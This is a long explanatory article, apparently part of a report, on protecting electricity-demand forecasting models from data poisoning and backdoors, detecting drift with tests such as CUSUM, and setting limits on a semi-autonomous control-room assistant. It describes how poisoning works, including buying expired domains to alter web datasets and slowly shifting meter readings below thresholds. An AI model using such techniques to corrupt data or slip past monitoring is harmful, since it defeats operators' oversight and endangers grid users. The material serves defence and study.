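The lack of a known case is evidence that poisoning is rarer than password theft, which is easier and gives attackers results sooner. It is weaker evidence that poisoning has never happened, because an operator whose forecast slowly got worse would probably blame drift or a faulty meter. A sensible operator would change its default passwords first and then adopt the cheaper defences below, several of which also catch accidental errors.

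### Provenance and signatures

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording the provenance of data and every later change in a signed database that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. Whoever changes a dataset signs the new version. The operator checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails. RAND, a US research institute, lists data governance and provenance as a control at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to operation.

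Suppose an engineer in the invented control room rescales the March readings from 12 feeders. The log would record who did it, when, and what the readings were before. If the forecast later goes wrong, the operator can find the models that used those readings, restore the old values and retrain. NIST describes methods, called poison forensics, that trace a bad prediction back to the training samples responsible. These methods are much more useful if the operator can then use the log to trace those samples to a particular meter or person.

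Hashes work especially well for data that a vendor downloads from the web. Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the content at those addresses. According to the joint guidance, controlling enough of one such dataset to poison it can cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original item, the vendor can discard anything that has changed.

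Like the authentication of a meter reading, a signature proves where data came from but not that the data is accurate. It gives no protection against a tampered sensor, an insider with the right to sign, or a weather company that unknowingly passes on temperatures from a broken station. The joint guidance acknowledges this limit for signed media files, whose metadata alone cannot show whether the content is "true".

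### Checks against physics and independent meters

To find out whether a reading is true, the operator has to compare it with something else. Water is a good case because it does not vanish. If a tank has a base area *A*, its level *L* changes over a short time Δ*t* according to

*A* Δ*L* = (inflow − outflow) Δ*t*

If a tank with a base of 100 square metres takes in 50 cubic metres an hour more than it releases, its level must rise by half a metre an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, either the sensor or a flow meter is wrong.

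In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) require training data to satisfy such relations before it can be used. In their main set-up, ten water plants, three of them malicious, train a shared detector. Each plant keeps its data private and sends only changes to the model's weights, so the coordinator can't inspect the readings. Instead, the plant supplies a cryptographic proof that a sample of its readings obeys the physical relations.

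The researchers used data from two physical testbeds and one simulated city network. Their check rejected none of 25 honest batches. On the SWaT testbed and the simulated network, it rejected every fabricated batch that broke the links between sensors. They then tested it against an attacker who knew these links and adjusted the false data to preserve them. Poisoning still reduced the share of attacks the detector caught, but the check removed 78% of that loss. The check clearly helped, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 57% to 97%.

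A check like this can only cover what the plant measures. With five relations, it flagged 12 of the 35 attacks recorded at SWaT, and with nine it flagged 20. False data can pass if they come from an unmetered stage or happen to obey the physics. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious plant could also submit a proof for genuine data and then train on something else.

A grid has a similar balance. Generation plus net imports must equal the demand on all feeders plus the losses in the wires. Suppose the invented operator has 500 feeders, each carrying 20 MW at the peak, and an attacker makes 15 of them (3%) under-report by 40%. Each of the 15 now reports 12 MW, so the reported total falls by 120 MW, or 1.2%. A model trained only on such readings will forecast peak demand about 120 MW too low.

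The acceptance limit would not catch this. The average error plus 2.2 standard deviations comes to 560 MW, which is under the 600 MW limit, yet demand would exceed the forecast plus reserve on about three days a year instead of one day in two years. The error would be even harder to detect if the operator calculated the actual peak by adding up the same feeder readings. The forecast and the "actual" figure would then be wrong by the same amount, so the average error would appear to be zero.

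Meters at power stations and at the borders of the grid avoid this problem if they do not share a computer network or a password with the feeder meters. If the two totals normally agree to within 50 MW after losses, a 120 MW gap stands out. Comparing the feeder readings with the meter on the transformer that supplies them narrows the search. On a transformer that serves ten feeders, one false reading would leave 8 MW out of 200 unexplained.

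The balance would miss a falsification of 30 MW, or one by an attacker who controls both sets of meters. It also can't be used to check temperatures, which don't add up in this way. The operator could instead compare the weather company's temperatures with readings from nearby stations.

### Limiting the influence of unusual readings

Robust estimation means fitting a model so that a few bad values cannot have a large effect. The simplest version is a limit on each reading. If the operator moves any reading more than 10% above or below a feeder's norm for the season to that limit, the 15 false readings of 12 MW enter the training data as 18 MW, and the forecast error drops from 120 MW to 30 MW.

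The same limit also removes real changes in demand from the training data. If new data centres double the demand on each of 15 feeders from 20 to 40 MW, total demand rises by 300 MW, but the training data include only 22 MW for each feeder. The model therefore learns 30 MW of the increase and misses the other 270 MW. The table shows how other limits would affect these two invented cases.

| Limit around the seasonal norm | Error from 15 false feeders | Error from 15 feeders with real growth |
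|---|---|---|
| None | 120 MW | 0 MW |
| 30% | 90 MW | 210 MW |
| 20% | 60 MW | 240 MW |
| 10% | 30 MW | 270 MW |
| 5% | 15 MW | 285 MW |

With a standard deviation of 200 MW, the model can tolerate an average error of 160 MW. Every limit in the table would therefore make the model fail after the growth, while the attack alone would not make it fail even with no limit. It is more useful to treat a reading over the limit as a reason to investigate. A data centre needs a connection agreement, so staff can look up whether the feeder has a new customer, confirm the reading at the transformer, and reset the norm. Doing this for fifteen feeders would take perhaps a day.

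A patient attacker could also shift the norm. If the operator recalculates it every year from readings it has accepted, an attacker who lowers the readings by just under 10% a year will have cut them by about 40% in five years without crossing the limit. Comparing each norm with its value from several years earlier would reveal the shift.

More elaborate methods build the limit into the training itself. Ordinary training squares each miss, so one of 1,000 MW counts 25 times as much as one of 200 MW, and a few wild readings can drag the whole model. Song and Wang allow for falsification by writing each past outcome as

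*yᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ*; *w*) + *eᵢ* + *zᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is the ordinary error and *zᵢ* is the falsified part, which is zero for honest readings. The computer estimates *w* and *z* together. It takes any miss below a chosen threshold as ordinary error. Above the threshold, it treats most of the miss as falsified, and the larger the miss, the less of it remains. If the threshold is 300 MW, a miss of 900 MW counts as 800 MW of falsification and 100 MW of ordinary error.

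They tested the method on hourly data from New England, training on 2013 and 2014 and forecasting 2015. In the attacks, they raised or lowered up to 80% of the load values in the training data. They report that the method was much more robust than a standard regression. Without an attack, the method's average error was 4.1%, practically the same as the standard model's. The paper is an unfinished draft, which is a reason to wait for someone to repeat the result.

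Song and Wang also assume that falsified values are further off than any ordinary error, but an attacker can make smaller changes. In their tests, they chose which values to alter at random, whereas the 15 feeders in the example are wrong every day. The total is always 120 MW too low, an error too small to cross a threshold of 300 MW, so the model would learn it as normal demand. The method has a better chance of catching the false values if it is applied to each feeder separately, because 12 MW instead of 20 MW is a large error for one feeder.

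### Separate partitions and a vote

Unlike the defences described so far, the one Levine and Feizi (2020) propose in *Deep Partition Aggregation* comes with a guarantee, which holds for a limited number of bad samples. They divide the training data into groups that share no samples, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. Since each sample belongs to one group, adding or removing a sample can change at most one vote.

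Suppose the invented operator trains 50 models to say whether today's peak will exceed 9,500 MW, and they vote 36 to 14 for yes. A model that switches from yes to no reduces the lead by two, so 11 switches produce a tie at 25 each. In general, the number of added or removed samples that cannot change the answer is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not. The guarantee here is therefore 11 samples if ties go to yes, and 10 if they go to no.

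Levine and Feizi assign samples to groups by a hash of their contents, so altering a sample may move it to another group and affect two votes. They count each alteration as one removal and one addition, so a guarantee against 11 changes covers only five altered samples. The operator could avoid this by assigning each day to a group by its date. An altered day would then stay in its group, and the guarantee would cover 11 altered days.

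*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends the idea from yes-or-no outputs to numerical forecasts by taking the median of the models' outputs. An attacker has to corrupt about half of the models to move the median outside the range of the uncorrupted models' forecasts, however extreme the false data are.

This method leaves each model with very little training data. Splitting three years of daily records into fifty groups would leave about 22 days in each, far too few to learn both summer and winter. The guarantee is also weaker for harder tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added or removed training samples on a simple set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on a harder set of photographs.

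The 15 false feeders corrupt every day in the records, so grouping the data by day would poison all 50 models. The operator could instead group it by feeder, with ten feeders to a model. The false feeders could then affect at most 15 of the 50 models, and the median output would stay within the range of the other 35. But ten feeders may not represent the whole network, and the operator would have to multiply each model's output by 50. The method is hardly practical for a small utility with 20 feeders.

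The joint guidance also recommends combining several models, because bad data may affect only some of them. That reasoning holds only if the models are trained on different data. Five models of different types trained on the same poisoned readings may well all give the same wrong answer.

The guarantee means only that a limited number of bad samples did not decide the vote. The models may still all give the wrong answer because demand has changed.

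### Testing for backdoors

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding backdoors, because the test data will almost never contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models usually behaved normally even when the input contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who tries a similar phrase may still miss the backdoor.

Some of the more direct methods NIST describes search for a small change to the input that reliably produces a wrong output, and others examine the model's internal workings. Most were developed for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. One requires thousands of comparison models. NIST also cites research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. If the model in the invented example forecasts a sharp drop for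 one rare pattern of readings, it may contain a backdoor, or it may have learned the effect of a public holiday.

A forecasting model with few inputs is easier to check because the operator can test nearly every combination of input values. Seven days of the week, 12 months, 51 whole-degree temperatures from −10 to 40 °C and 40 levels of yesterday's peak make 171,360 combinations, which an ordinary computer can run quickly. An engineer can then look for places where the forecast jumps by hundreds of megawatts between neighbouring temperatures, or falls as a hot day gets hotter. This would also expose many targeted attacks, including the one on hot afternoons.

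The search becomes impossible if the model takes all 500 feeder readings as separate inputs, because even two levels per feeder give about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. An operator could give the model regional totals instead, accepting a slightly less accurate forecast so that it can test the model. The operator does not have this option with a vendor's language model, which accepts any text as input.

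## Detecting drift and deciding when to act

A model trained on unpoisoned data can still become inaccurate if customers change their habits after the data is collected. To catch this, the operator has to keep testing the model while it is in service and decide beforehand which test results would prompt action.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Let *x* be a model's inputs, such as temperature and weekday, and *y* the outcome, here the day's peak demand. P(*x*) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each outcome is once the inputs are known. Either distribution can change while the other stays the same.

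A hot summer changes P(*x*). The invented operator sees more days at 34 °C than its training data contained, but a 34 °C day brings the same demand as before. If customers buy air conditioners, P(*y*|*x*) changes, and a 34 °C day may then bring 300 MW more demand. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of detection methods, calls these two changes virtual drift and real drift. It also sorts changes by pace. A lockdown is abrupt, air conditioners spread gradually, and a tourist season recurs every year.

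A change in the inputs does little harm if the model was trained on enough similar days. It becomes dangerous when it takes the model outside its operating domain, which for the invented forecast ends at 35 °C. A change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome makes the forecast wrong even on ordinary days.

### Tests on the inputs

Many monitoring tools watch the inputs because they are available at once. The population stability index (PSI) divides the data into groups and compares their sizes. If *pᵢ* is the share of the training data in group *i* and *qᵢ* is the share of the recent data,

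PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The index is zero when all the shares match. Under a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which deals with credit scoring.

Suppose the invented operator sorts the days of three past summers by temperature into four equal groups, from coolest to hottest. In a hot summer, 10%, 20%, 25% and 45% of the days fall into these groups. The PSI is 0.27, which counts as a substantial change under the rule. If people still use electricity in the heat as they did before, the forecast is as accurate as it was and the alarm is false.

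The rule of thumb also does not account for the amount of data. According to the review, the value that should count as unusual falls as the sample size grows and rises with the number of groups. With only 30 recent days and four groups, the PSI would average about 0.11 even if the weather had not changed. With ten groups it would average about 0.33, which counts as substantial under the rule.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no groups. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of days with a temperature of *t* or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the recent and past shares:

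*D* = max |*F*recent(*t*) − *F*past(*t*)|

In the hot summer, 30% of days fall in what used to be the cooler half, so *D* is at least 0.20. For 92 recent days and 276 past ones, a gap above 1.36 × √(1/92 + 1/276), or about 0.16, would occur by chance 5% of the time. This test therefore also raises an alarm about a forecast that may be working well. Hot days come in runs, which makes chance gaps more common than the formula assumes. An operator that tests ten inputs every month at the 5% level can expect a false alarm about every two months.

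Neither test would detect a new data centre that adds 100 MW. The temperature and weekday inputs would stay the same, and the recent consumption input would rise by only 1%, which is too little to distinguish from much larger seasonal swings.

*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports the same thing for a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, fell sharply in the second evaluation period, and neither the PSI nor the amount of missing data explained the fall. Input tests are still worth running because they show when a model is entering untested conditions, but they are a poor substitute for checking its errors.

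### Tests on the errors

The simplest test of the invented forecast raises an alarm when a single day's error (actual minus forecast) exceeds three standard deviations, or 600 MW, in either direction. If the model is healthy and its errors follow a bell curve, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software vendor SigmaXL, gives the resulting average as one false alarm every 370 observations.

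Now suppose demand rises and the average error becomes 100 MW, half a standard deviation. The 600 MW alarm threshold is then only 2.5 standard deviations above the new average. The chance of an alarm on any one day rises to 0.64%, so the operator takes about 155 days on average to detect the bias. The test is slow because it uses only one day's error at a time.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, remembers them. The operator keeps two running totals, one for forecasts that are too low and one for forecasts that are too high. If *eₜ* is the error on day *t*,

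*Uₜ* = max(0, *Uₜ*₋₁ + *eₜ* − 50)

*Lₜ* = max(0, *Lₜ*₋₁ − *eₜ* − 50)

The 50 MW allowance is half the bias the operator wants to detect. Errors of 250, −100 and 300 MW on three successive days would take *U* from zero to 200, then to 50, then to 300. The alarm sounds when either total passes 1,600 MW. In a healthy model, subtracting the allowance each day keeps bringing both totals back towards zero. With a bias of 100 MW, *U* rises by an average of 50 MW a day.

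*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of days until one total raises an alarm:

*N* = (exp(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

Everything here is in standard deviations of 200 MW. The threshold is 8, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, or 9.166. Δ is the bias minus the allowance. With no bias, Δ is −0.25 and *N* is about 738 days for each total. Because there are two totals, a false alarm comes about every 369 days, almost exactly as often as with the simpler test. With a bias of 100 MW, Δ for *U* is +0.25 and *N* is about 29 days. (*L* hardly matters in this case, because the bias pushes it towards zero.)

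The table applies the same calculations to other biases.

| Average error | Days to an alarm, single errors above 600 MW | Days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW (false alarms) | 370 | 369 |
| 50 MW | 281 | 84 |
| 100 MW | 155 | 29 |
| 160 MW | 72 | 15 |
| 300 MW | 15 | 7 |
| 600 MW | 2 | 3 |

The simpler test performs better only when the change is very large, so an operator could sensibly run both and accept a few more false alarms. The CUSUM should keep running through each monthly retraining of the model, because resetting it to zero would discard the evidence just as it was about to reach the threshold.

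These figures assume that each day's error is independent of the last, but real errors are often correlated. A forecast that underestimates the first day of a heatwave will probably underestimate the second. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.3 between one day's error and the next would make the CUSUM raise a false alarm about every two months instead of once a year. Staff who investigate six false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously. The operator can avoid this by running the CUSUM on the errors from its trial and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough, although the CUSUM will then detect real changes more slowly.

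A CUSUM of this kind tracks the average error and may miss a growing spread, which also uses up reserves. The acceptance limit covers both, but checking a model against it takes time. With 30 days of errors, the estimate of the average plus 2.2 standard deviations is uncertain by about 70 MW, so a model whose true figure is 540 MW would appear to break the 600 MW limit roughly one time in five. Using 90 days reduces the uncertainty to about 40 MW but delays the decision.

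ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a preset size of change. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries every way of cutting it into an older part with *n*₀ values and a newer part with *n*₁. If the errors are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it discards older data when the two averages differ by more than

√( ½ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(4*n*/δ) )

where *n* is the total number of values and δ is the chance of a false alarm the operator will accept. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, which also tells staff roughly when the change began.

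With daily data, this caution means that ADWIN detects only large shifts. If the errors lie between −1,000 and 1,000 MW, δ is 5%, and the window holds 200 older days and 100 newer ones, the averages must differ by 550 MW before ADWIN signals drift. A refined formula that uses the errors' actual spread lowers this to just under 300 MW, still three times the bias that the CUSUM detects in a month. ADWIN is better suited to meters that report every few minutes.

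*AdaptLSTM* (2026) notes that most drift detectors target classification and that few researchers have applied them directly to forecasts. Its own detector for computing workloads also compares two windows but sets its threshold from validation data, much as the trial errors would be used for the CUSUM suggested above.

### When the true outcome arrives late or never

The operator can check a demand forecast against the actual peak every evening, but has no such check for a model that predicts transformer failures. If the model flags a transformer and a crew replaces it, nobody will ever know whether it would have failed. Counting the failures that still happen doesn't help much, since there may be few in a given year whether the model is good or useless. Demand forecasts have a milder form of this problem. If the dispatcher responds to a high forecast by paying factories to cut consumption,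 the actual peak falls and the forecast looks too high, unless staff add the avoided demand back before calculating the error.

Engineers can recover some of the missing outcomes by taking removed transformers apart and recording whether the fault was there. This tests the warnings but doesn't reveal faults that produced no warning. For those, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a method from medicine, in which radiologists would read a random sample of the X-rays that a system had passed as normal without human review.

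A grid operator could likewise inspect a random sample of the transformers its model did not flag. If it inspects 100 of 5,000 and finds two with serious faults, the best estimate is 100 missed faults across the network, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 350. A sample this size can reveal that a model is very bad, but it is too small for comparing two decent models. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), which includes a case study on UK electricity-market data, proposes choosing adaptively where to collect outcomes. That could help an operator that can make only a few inspections, although it would still need to select part of the sample at random to get an unbiased estimate.

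While staff wait for outcomes, they can watch for indirect signs of drift. *TRIAGE*, a medical review, lists shifts in the predicted risks, in the model's confidence and in its inputs, and recommends combining them with periodic tests on new cases. CISA and its partners give a similar example for predictive maintenance, in which statistical process control is used to detect outliers in the predicted downtime. That would catch a model that suddenly forecasts a month of downtime for every generator, but not one that makes plausible but wrong predictions.

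In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to monitor a model without knowing patients' outcomes, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted deaths within two weeks, and the monitor compared the model's recent predictions with those it made on older data. The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed the number of certain blood tests it ordered, and the model did become less accurate for patients with respiratory diseases. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test, although an engineer who knew only that the laboratory equipment had changed might have expected one. The researchers simulated deployment with past records, so they could check every alarm against outcomes that a live system would not yet have.

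### How much models drift in practice

The most quoted figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four types of model to 32 datasets and found that accuracy declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination, each time training the model on one year of data, testing it on later data, and dividing the new squared error by the original.

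The 91% is a poor guide to how many deployed models will drift. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waits at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in one city. Many of the datasets therefore closely resemble each other, and none concerns a power grid. The study doesn't state how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded. It also left each model unchanged after training, whereas many operators retrain theirs. Some of the failures are unsurprising, because a random forest, one of the four model types tested, averages past outcomes and can't forecast a share price above the highest in its training data. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a later review, also warns against reading the 91% as the share of tools that will degrade.

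The study also found that, on one dataset, a linear model remained accurate while a neural network trained on the same data got much worse after about a year. Changes in the data alone could not explain the difference, which is another reason to monitor each model's errors.

An abrupt change in demand can make forecasts much less accurate, as happened during the 2020 lockdowns. The electricity company EDF relies mainly on a type of model that adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other influences. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a model of this type on French data. Its average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month, and experts at the time had to correct forecasts by hand. The tests used observed temperatures, so errors would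 have been somewhat larger with weather forecasts.

A version that adjusted the weight of each curve every day reduced the first month's error to 3.66%. When the researchers also specified the date the lockdown began, the error fell to 2.73%, a further reduction almost as large as the one from the automatic adjustment.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that load forecasts for California were 5.39% too high in April 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier. German forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. Tracking only the size of the German errors would have suggested that the forecasts had improved, which is a good reason to keep the sign and run a CUSUM in both directions.

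In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses complained that it went off too often. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts a day three weeks after the first COVID-19 case than three weeks before it. The researchers did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving sicker patients on the wards. The case shows that staff can get a model stopped when it creates too much work, but it does not prove that the model had become less accurate.

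These cases are old, and there are still few recent studies of models in live use. One of them, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), tested the sepsis model's successor on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new model outperformed the old one at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. This variation is between sites rather than over time, but it shows that an alert threshold chosen at one site can work badly at another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

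*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares a company's practice of retraining its computing capacity forecasting models every month with retraining them only when a test detects drift. Retraining only after detected drift took less time, and in most cases accuracy changed little or improved. For some machines, however, monthly retraining was significantly more accurate, so a drift test does not completely replace a schedule.

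Other recent work uses past records to follow models over longer periods. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% of its performance in two years at a second health system, while a method designed to resist drift lost 2.6%. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a fraud detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions did better in every period but also declined. A forecast of electricity demand should be easier to maintain than a fraud detector, because fraudsters adapt to avoid detection.

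These studies are strong evidence that drift happens, but only weak evidence of how fast a particular grid forecast will drift. The invented operator would learn more about that speed from a year of its own forecast errors than from any of these studies.

### What to do after an alarm

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop. The invented operator already has both, since it uses the CUSUM for the warning and the acceptance limit for the stop.

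Suppose the CUSUM raises an alarm and the average error is 100 MW. With the standard deviation still at 200 MW, the average plus 2.2 standard deviations is 540 MW, so the model may stay in use. Switching to the fallback would be a mistake, because the same formula gives 660 MW for it. The operator should keep forecasting with the model while investigating the alarm.

The operator can restrict the model in the meantime. The dispatcher might still see the forecast while the assistant loses permission to act on it without approval. If the large errors all occur on hot weekdays, the operator could use the fallback on those days only. It could also add 100 MW to every forecast, a correction that takes a minute to make or undo. But if the bias exists only in hot weather, the correction will make forecasts for cool days worse.

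If the model exceeds the acceptance limit, the operator withdraws it and uses the fallback with its larger reserve. Between 600 and 660 MW the model may still be slightly better than the fallback, but the operator withdraws it anyway because its errors have an unknown cause and may keep growing. The fallback has to be ready when this happens. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, put neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023 and kept its old model running beside them, according to Verdict. A utility that does this can switch back to the old model the same day, and a widening gap between the two forecasts is a warning. Hydro-Québec planned to drop the old model once staff trusted the new one, but an old model costs little to keep running and is most useful after staff have stopped worrying about the new one.

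Retraining should come after the investigation, because the best data to use depend on the cause. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a forecasting model that adapted to the low demand of the 2020 lockdowns and kept forecasting too low for much of the following year, after demand had recovered. Obst and colleagues had a similar problem when they adjusted their French model using data from Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier. On the first two days, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the original. From mid-April, its average error was 6.09%, almost twice the original's, because Italian demand had recovered faster.

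Routine retraining can also correct too little of the drift. If the hypothetical operator trains on three years of data, weighting every day equally, one new month makes up about 3% of the total. A model with no input that reveals the new data centre would then learn only about 3 MW of the extra 100 MW. Adding the data centre's contracted demand as an input would work much better, but only someone who had found the cause would know to do it.

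Sometimes a new alarm threshold is enough to correct for drift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tests an attack detector for an industrial testbed. The detector was trained on data from 2015 and performed much worse on data from later years, and a rising rate of false alarms revealed the problem. Recalibrating the threshold extended the detector's useful life. Retraining was more reliable where the testbed's configuration had changed, as one would expect when the relation between the readings changes.

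### Telling drift from a failed sensor or an attack

A CUSUM cannot identify the cause of a bias. The 15 falsified feeders in the earlier example also made the forecast about 120 MW too low, and the CUSUM would detect that in about 22 days, provided the operator measures the actual peak with independent meters. Staff should therefore pause retraining as soon as the alarm sounds and save the inputs, logs and model file. If the cause is poisoning, retraining would fit the model to more false data.

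The next step is to rerun recent forecasts with the saved model and inputs. If the results differ from the original forecasts, somebody has changed the software or the file. If they match, staff can run the model again with the actual temperatures. If the bias then disappears, the weather company's forecast is at fault and the demand model is fine.

If the bias remains, engineers repeat the balance check of the feeder readings against generation and imports. If the check passes, the readings are probably right and demand has changed. New connection agreements, sales of air conditioners or new shifts at a factory may explain the change. If the check fails, the transformer meters show which feeders to inspect.

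A failed sensor usually affects one feeder. Its reading may freeze, jump on the day of a repair, or differ from a portable meter by a constant factor. Sensors can also degrade slowly, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists as a source of drift in military AI. An attack is more likely if readings from several feeders are wrong in the same direction, particularly if the feeders share a supplier, a network link or a password. The speed of the change is weak evidence, since Kravchik and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed by changing the data slowly. A technician's check with a portable meter is more reliable. If the meter on the feeder is correct but the database holds a different number, something between them has altered the reading, and the security team should take over.

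In some cases, the operator will not know for days whether an attack or a fault caused the readings. The operator can meanwhile keep the readings out of retraining and arrange for the equipment to be repaired, which does little harm if the cause turns out to be a loose wire.

### Haven't operators always monitored their forecasts?

Many engineers would say that none of this is new, and for large, sudden changes they are largely right. Utilities calculated forecast errors long before anyone called their models AI, and dispatchers notice a bad forecast because they have to find the missing power. In 2020, French experts stepped in within weeks, and Michigan's nurses needed no statistical test to notice a problem.

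Few dispatchers would notice a small bias in the demand forecast, particularly if they work in shifts. With a bias of half a standard deviation, the forecast is too low on about 69% of days instead of 50%, or about seven days in a typical ten-day stretch instead of five. Yet the number of days on which demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve rises from one in two years to more than two a year.

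What operators were required to do, what they recorded and how they responded also matter. The closest NERC standard, MOD-031, provides only for a yearly comparison, and no NERC standard requires a utility to set an alarm threshold for a daily forecast. A utility may store every forecast error without recording that anyone reviewed it. Even if someone does review the errors, the utility may have no rule about who can withdraw the model.

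Hospitals, where researchers have studied this more closely, have the same weakness. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes AI monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc, and dependent on user complaints or later reviews. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that drift was a common problem for interviewees. Grid operators may well do better, since they see the actual outcome every evening and pay for their mistakes the same day.

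An operator that already monitors its forecasts well would have little to add. It could show an auditor the threshold it set, the date of each alarm, the cause staff found and the name of the person who decided what to do. The CUSUM's two running totals fit in a spreadsheet, so even a small utility could keep this record for its demand forecast.

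## Setting limits on what a semi-autonomous system may do

After a drift alarm, the hypothetical operator can stop its assistant from acting alone. To do this quickly, the operator must already have decided how much authority each kind of action needs and have equipment that enforces that decision.

### Four levels of authority

An AI system may advise, act after approval, act unless someone vetoes it in time, or act and report afterwards. These levels of autonomy differ most when the dispatcher is busy, so the operator has to decide what happens if nobody responds.

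| Level | Example from the invented control room | If the dispatcher does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The assistant warns that reserves will be short at four o'clock | Nothing happens |
| Action after approval | It prepares an order to start a gas unit and waits | The unit stays off, even if the grid needs it |
| Action unless vetoed | It announces a 20 MW change and makes it ten minutes later | The change goes ahead unread |
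| Action reported afterwards | It makes the change and lists it on a screen | The change stays until someone reverses it |

No level of autonomy is safe for every action. Waiting for approval does little harm when the assistant proposes a change to save fuel, but it could cause a blackout when reserves are running out.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses three broader modes: human control with AI assistance, joint decisions, and full AI control that can fall back to less automation after a fault. The framework comes from AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The joint-decision mode covers both advice that a person can reject and independent action by the AI, so an operator would have to separate the two before writing a rule.

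Existing tools for grid operators are mostly at the first two levels. GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses in its control room, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and staff choose which to use and carry them out themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that ranks possible actions in under three seconds. The operator tries them in a simulator and confirms one, which the system then applies to the live grid.

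### What access rules check

Suppose the hypothetical assistant lowers a gas unit from 180 to 160 MW. The control system checks that the assistant's account is genuine, that the account may command this unit, and that 160 MW is a valid setting. All three checks pass, and the log records a valid command from an authorised account. The log entry would be the same if the command were based on a forecast that was 700 MW too low.

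Access rules treat people in the same way, but operators also train and certify their dispatchers, who usually have a colleague at the next desk. Narrower permissions would limit the damage the assistant could do but would not help it choose well, because it may need to lower a unit on a cool morning and leave the same unit alone on a hot afternoon.

### Limits on commands

The operator can add limits that depend on the assistant's request. They belong in a separate program between the assistant and the generators, so that a fault in the assistant cannot switch them off.

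The program starts with a list of permitted commands and rejects anything else. The hypothetical assistant might be allowed to raise or lower the output of ten gas units, but not to open a circuit breaker, change a relay's settings or edit its own limits.

It then checks how large each command is and how often commands are sent. For example, each command might be allowed to change a unit's output by at most 20 MW, after which the assistant must leave that unit alone for 15 minutes. Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE, has similar rules for programs that run a simulated grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which a program may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per region every five minutes.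 The program must then wait 15 minutes before changing the same equipment again.

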